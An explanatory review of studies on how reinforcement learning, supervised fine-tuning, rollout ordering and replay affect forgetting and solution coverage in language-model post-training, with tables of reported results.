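In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For each task, they trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on the same questions with different settings. Supervised fine-tuning used fixed answers from other models, such as DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, instruction following and programming.

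At equal accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their earlier scores, while the fine-tuned models did worse on earlier tasks. The loss was worst in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp fall on other tasks. Using a larger model did not prevent the loss, as models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all lost other abilities when fine-tuned to high accuracy on chemistry.

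Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern with other models and tasks. They fine-tuned on correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and trained task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: loss elsewhere |
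|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The other tasks include two tests of safe behaviour, which fine-tuning often weakens, so not all of this loss is a loss of skill. Neither study included questions with short factual answers and no options to choose from, so neither shows how well the models kept rare facts.

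### Measuring how far a model has moved

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for something that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original and trained models' outputs on the new task. If the original model gives each possible output a probability p and the trained model gives it q, the divergence is

KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

Suppose a model can solve a problem with algebra or with a diagram, and both methods always work. The original model uses algebra 80% of the time. If the trained model uses it 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.04. If it uses algebra only 20% of the time, the divergence is about 0.83. Accuracy is 100% in every case, so it doesn't measure how much the model has changed.

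Suppose a model solves some problems with algebra and others with diagrams. Reinforcement learning would give it no reason to change how often it uses each method, because both earn the full reward. Fine-tuning on solutions that all use diagrams would push the model towards diagrams, even though its algebra was correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple classifier that fine-tuning can cause forgetting even if every example is correct, because the model also learns the examples' style.

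To test the explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to label pictures of clothes and handwritten digits, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one, and likewise for odd digits, so many different sets of labels were perfectly correct. KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes, while measures of how far the parameters had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. The researchers also calculated which correct set of labels was closest to the network's original outputs. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of training answers evidently matters more than the method.

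In the language models, the same kind of curve accounted for 71% of the variation. Other experiments have given less consistent results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that models with higher divergence forgot more after training on one dataset, but often forgot less after training on another. Each comparison had only six models. Chen and colleagues also found that the link between divergence and forgetting did not always hold. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), safety and helpfulness did fall as models moved further from their starting point during training on GSM8K, though larger models lost less.

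One possible reason for the mixed results is that the divergence is measured in the wrong place. A model could answer chemistry questions much as before and still have changed how it reads maps. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that divergence on the new task predicts forgetting only if the old and new tasks are similar. They prove that the average reward on an old task can change by at most

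B√(HD/2)

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer and D is the average divergence per token on the old task. The limit is loose. For answers of up to 1,000 tokens and a divergence of only 0.001 per token, it still allows accuracy to fall by 71 points. It does identify what a developer would need to measure, but that requires examples of the old tasks.

### Where reinforcement learning still does harm

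Luo and colleagues also found substantial forgetting with reinforcement learning itself. They trained models that process pictures and text on five tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. They chose recent datasets because a model may have seen older ones in pretraining, which could make the skills they test easier to keep. Standard reinforcement learning damaged performance on the earlier tasks. The usual penalty for moving away from the previous model slowed new learning and did not prevent this forgetting.

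*Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared released reasoning models that process images and text with the models they were built from. Those built from Qwen vision models generally did worse than the originals on tests of perception and robustness. MiMo-VL, from a different family, scored close to its earlier version, perhaps because its developers had rewarded a wider range of abilities. The comparison is observational, and the models differ in their data, training methods and answer formats. One of them, Vision-R1-7B, scored zero on a test about diagrams, which looks more like a problem with how it gave its answers than a complete loss of ability.

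Phan and colleagues provide firmer but narrower evidence from a controlled run. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only on reasoning problems, its score for marking out objects in pictures fell from 65.1 to 57.6 and its score for reading text in images fell by about a point, but its scores on the other seven tests rose.

Reinforcement learning can also narrow the range of problems a model solves within the trained task. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared 14 pretrained models with their finished versions on three sets of tool-use tasks. For Gemma 4 31B on WebShop, a simulated online shop, they sorted the tasks by how often each version succeeded in 128 attempts.

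| Result in 128 attempts | Pretrained model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The finished model was more dependable, but the pretrained one solved far more tasks at least once. The "sharpening tax" puts a number on this change. It starts from the average, over every smaller number of attempts k, of

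(pass@128 − pass@k) / (1 − pass@1)

The tax is how much the pretrained model gains from trying again minus how much the finished model gains, and it was positive in 36 of 42 comparisons. A positive tax does not always mean a loss, because a model that finds the same solutions sooner also gains less from extra attempts. Coverage, meaning pass@k with a large k, is easier to interpret.

These 42 comparisons are observational too. The developers have not fully disclosed how they trained the finished models, and Oh and colleagues gave the pretrained models a special prompt and looser rules for tool use while turning off the finished models' written reasoning. So they also trained a Qwen model themselves on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. One common form of reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on a single attempt from 20.7% to 46.5% but lowered its coverage in 128 attempts from 76.6%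 to 55.0%.

The researchers avoided part of that loss by making the model's answers more random on puzzles it usually failed and less random on those it usually solved. With the rest of the method unchanged, single-attempt accuracy reached 61.1% and coverage 69.7%. More varied attempts at a hard puzzle make it more likely that one succeeds and can be rewarded in training.

### Recorded rollouts in their original order

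After a reinforcement learning run, a developer may want to reuse the successful rollouts to fine-tune another model. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (November 2026), Shen, Milani and colleagues at New York University and Microsoft showed that the order of these rollouts matters. They saved correct rollouts from groups that also contained wrong ones, then fine-tuned two copies of the original model on them for one pass each. One copy received the rollouts in the order the run had produced them, and the other received them in random order.

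| Task and model | One attempt, in order | One attempt, shuffled | 64 attempts, in order | 64 attempts, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 23.2% | 26.0% | 51.9% | 59.4% |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 21.5% | 22.2% | 46.8% | 52.1% |
| Code, Qwen2.5-3B | 66.1% | 64.8% | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| Code, Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2% | 57.0% | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| Code, Qwen3-1.7B | 61.7% | 62.8% | 77.6% | 79.3% |
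| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 51.0% | 47.9% | 79.6% | 79.2% |

Shuffling improved coverage in five of the six cases and single-attempt accuracy in four, but it did not remove the whole loss. The original Qwen2.5-3B solved 63.6% of the mathematics problems in 64 attempts, more than either fine-tuned copy.

The researchers recorded the best success rate that the model reached on each problem during training. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B started with an average success rate of 15.5%. Training in order raised the average best rate by 15.6 points, but the model had lost 7.9 of those points by the end. Training with shuffled rollouts raised it slightly less, by 14.0 points, but the model lost only 3.6 points, less than half as much.

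Order matters because the rollouts change during a run. A group of answers that are all right or all wrong gives the model nothing to learn from (see the previous section), so the problems that contribute change as the model improves. The methods it uses to solve them change too. The end of the file therefore contains a different mixture from the beginning, and a model that trains on the file in order drifts towards the later mixture. Shuffling spreads early and late rollouts throughout training.

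The losses on individual rollouts fit this explanation. When Llama trained on the code rollouts in order, its loss on solutions it had already seen stopped falling and began to rise slowly. That loss stayed lower when the rollouts were shuffled, although both copies of the model fitted the newest batch about equally well. The disappearance of mastered problems was not the only cause. When the researchers repeated the experiment with correct rollouts from groups in which every answer was right, Qwen's coverage in mathematics was still lower with ordered rollouts (52.3%) than with shuffled ones (60.4%).

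### Replaying earlier successes

Developers can't shuffle rollouts during reinforcement learning, because the model hasn't generated the later ones yet. They can save successful rollouts and train on some of them again alongside new ones, a method called replay. Shen and colleagues mainly replayed rollouts for problems that the model now seldom solved, and waited before replaying the same problem.

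Replay raised coverage in all eight combinations of task and model, and single-attempt accuracy in seven. For Qwen2.5-3B in mathematics, it raised coverage in 64 attempts from 54.0% with standard reinforcement learning to 62.7%, almost the original model's 63.6%. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it raised single-attempt accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3% and coverage from 68.8% to 75.5%, still below the original model's 77.3%. In mathematics, replay therefore mostly preserved solutions the original model could already find.

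Using stored solutions also helped the model learn more on puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Standard reinforcement learning stalled at 31.8% accuracy, whether the model had one attempt or 64. Once the model had forgotten how to solve a puzzle, it stopped producing right answers that training could reward. Stored solutions restored the reward signal, and single-attempt accuracy reached 58.6%.

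The usual alternative to replay is to penalise the model for diverging from the original model. In mathematics, this limited what the model learned and still allowed more forgetting than replay did. In code, a strong penalty preserved coverage but sharply reduced the gains. The penalty cannot specifically protect a solution that the model discovered during training, because the original model may rarely have produced it.

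Standard training and replay used the same number of updates, but each replay update included extra examples, so extra training may explain some of the improvement. The tests used models with at most 8 billion parameters. The test problems were new but of the same kind as the training problems, so the results measure forgetting within that type of task and don't show whether the models lost knowledge of the world.

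### A skill that broke and came back

Some damage appears only when a developer trains the model again. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) trained copies of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems, changing only an adapter, a small set of added parameters. Sheikh trained one copy on 579 solutions about eight times each, a second on the same problems just as often but with a new solution each time, and a third on 4,480 solutions to different problems once each.

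All three adapters solved about 95% of the test problems. Sheikh then trained each one further on data that did not teach mathematics. The mild stage used 8,544 everyday instructions, and the two harsh stages used a learning rate three times as high but lasted only 20 updates.

| First stage of training | Before further training | After mild instruction training | After harsh instruction training | After harsh training on bare answers |
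|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated solutions | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Repeated problems, new solutions | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| Each solution once | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |

Repeating the problems with new solutions did no harm, so it was the repeated wording that made the skill fragile. The effect went in the same direction in further runs, but its size varied almost fivefold. Some pretraining mixtures repeat data more times than this, though the results for a small adapter may not carry over to pretraining.

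The model still had its mathematics but evidently needed to relearn how to reason through an answer. After harsh instruction training, five updates on new worked solutions closed 98% of the gap with the copy that had seen each solution once. Those solutions could have taught some mathematics, so Sheikh also tried a collection in which the original model reasoned through everyday requests that involved almost no mathematics. Twenty updates on this collection closed 98% of the gap after harsh instruction training and 97% after training on bare answers.

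Prompting was a much worse test of whether the ability remained. The main scores already came from runs where Sheikh started the model's reasoning for it. Adding "Wait" whenever the model stopped too early recovered only 41% of the extra loss after harsh instruction training and 6.5% after training on bare answers. An ability can therefore look lost even after the model has been given a few hints.

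This evidence concerns a skill the model had before the experiment. Sheikh also taught the model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7, which it could hardly do before. Repeating solutions mainly slowed learning of this new skill, and harsh instruction training wiped it out in all three copies of the model. The experiments did not test whether facts that seem forgotten come back in the same way.

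### Choosing safeguards

On-policy data, meaning answers written by the model being trained, has the best evidence for protecting other abilities, but the answers have to come from a fairly recent version of the model. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models on correct answers that the original model had written, the models still forgot a lot. Generating new answers before each pass largely prevented this and matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning. The developer has to pay to generate and check those answers. The method also needs a model that sometimes solves the task. The model Sheikh used solved 0.2% of base-7 multiplication problems, so Sheikh had to use a program to write the solutions.

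Recorded rollouts are a source of training data that requires less compute. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on answers generated during a reinforcement learning run also reduced forgetting. Shuffling these answers takes almost no compute, and the Microsoft results support shuffling for coverage, though it lowered single-attempt accuracy in two of the six cases.

Replay needs storage and extra training, but a small amount can be enough. When Sheikh replaced 6.25% of the later training data with the earlier solutions, the damage from gentle instruction training practically disappeared. After harsh instruction training, accuracy was 91.5% with replay and 59.3% without it. After training on bare answers, it was 55.8% with replay and 22.5% without it. These results are better than the simple theory in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) would suggest.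 The theory treats old and new behaviour as competing for a fixed total of probability, so this replay share would leave the old behaviour with only 6.25% of the total. A real model can often use the prompt to select the right behaviour, so the two need not compete so directly.

Mixing in general data protects abilities outside the trained task if the mixture covers them. In Phan and colleagues' experiment, drawing equally from reasoning and general sources kept the object-marking score at 65.2 but lowered the score on a visual mathematics test from 40.7 to 36.1. The scores rose to 67.2 and 40.8 when training gave more weight to the objectives that were improving or fluctuating most. The general data included perception tasks similar to the one that had suffered, and models trained on three simpler mixtures still scored below the original model at reading text in images. For a text model,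 a developer would probably want encyclopedia pages or factual questions in the mixture if recall matters, though this would leave less training for the new skill.

Developers can only find out whether these methods worked by testing the model outside the trained domain. A factual quiz without multiple-choice options would fill the largest gap in these studies, and instruction following and code are worth testing after training on mathematics. To detect a loss of coverage on the trained task, the developer also needs several attempts per problem. Generating 64 attempts takes about 64 times as much compute as generating one, but Oh and colleagues found that eight were enough to rank models by their sharpening tax with fair accuracy. If the model will go through another training stage, the developer should repeat the tests afterwards, because the differences between Sheikh's three copies appeared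 only then. If a score falls, a short round of format training on a spare copy can show whether the model still has the skill before the developer retrains it.
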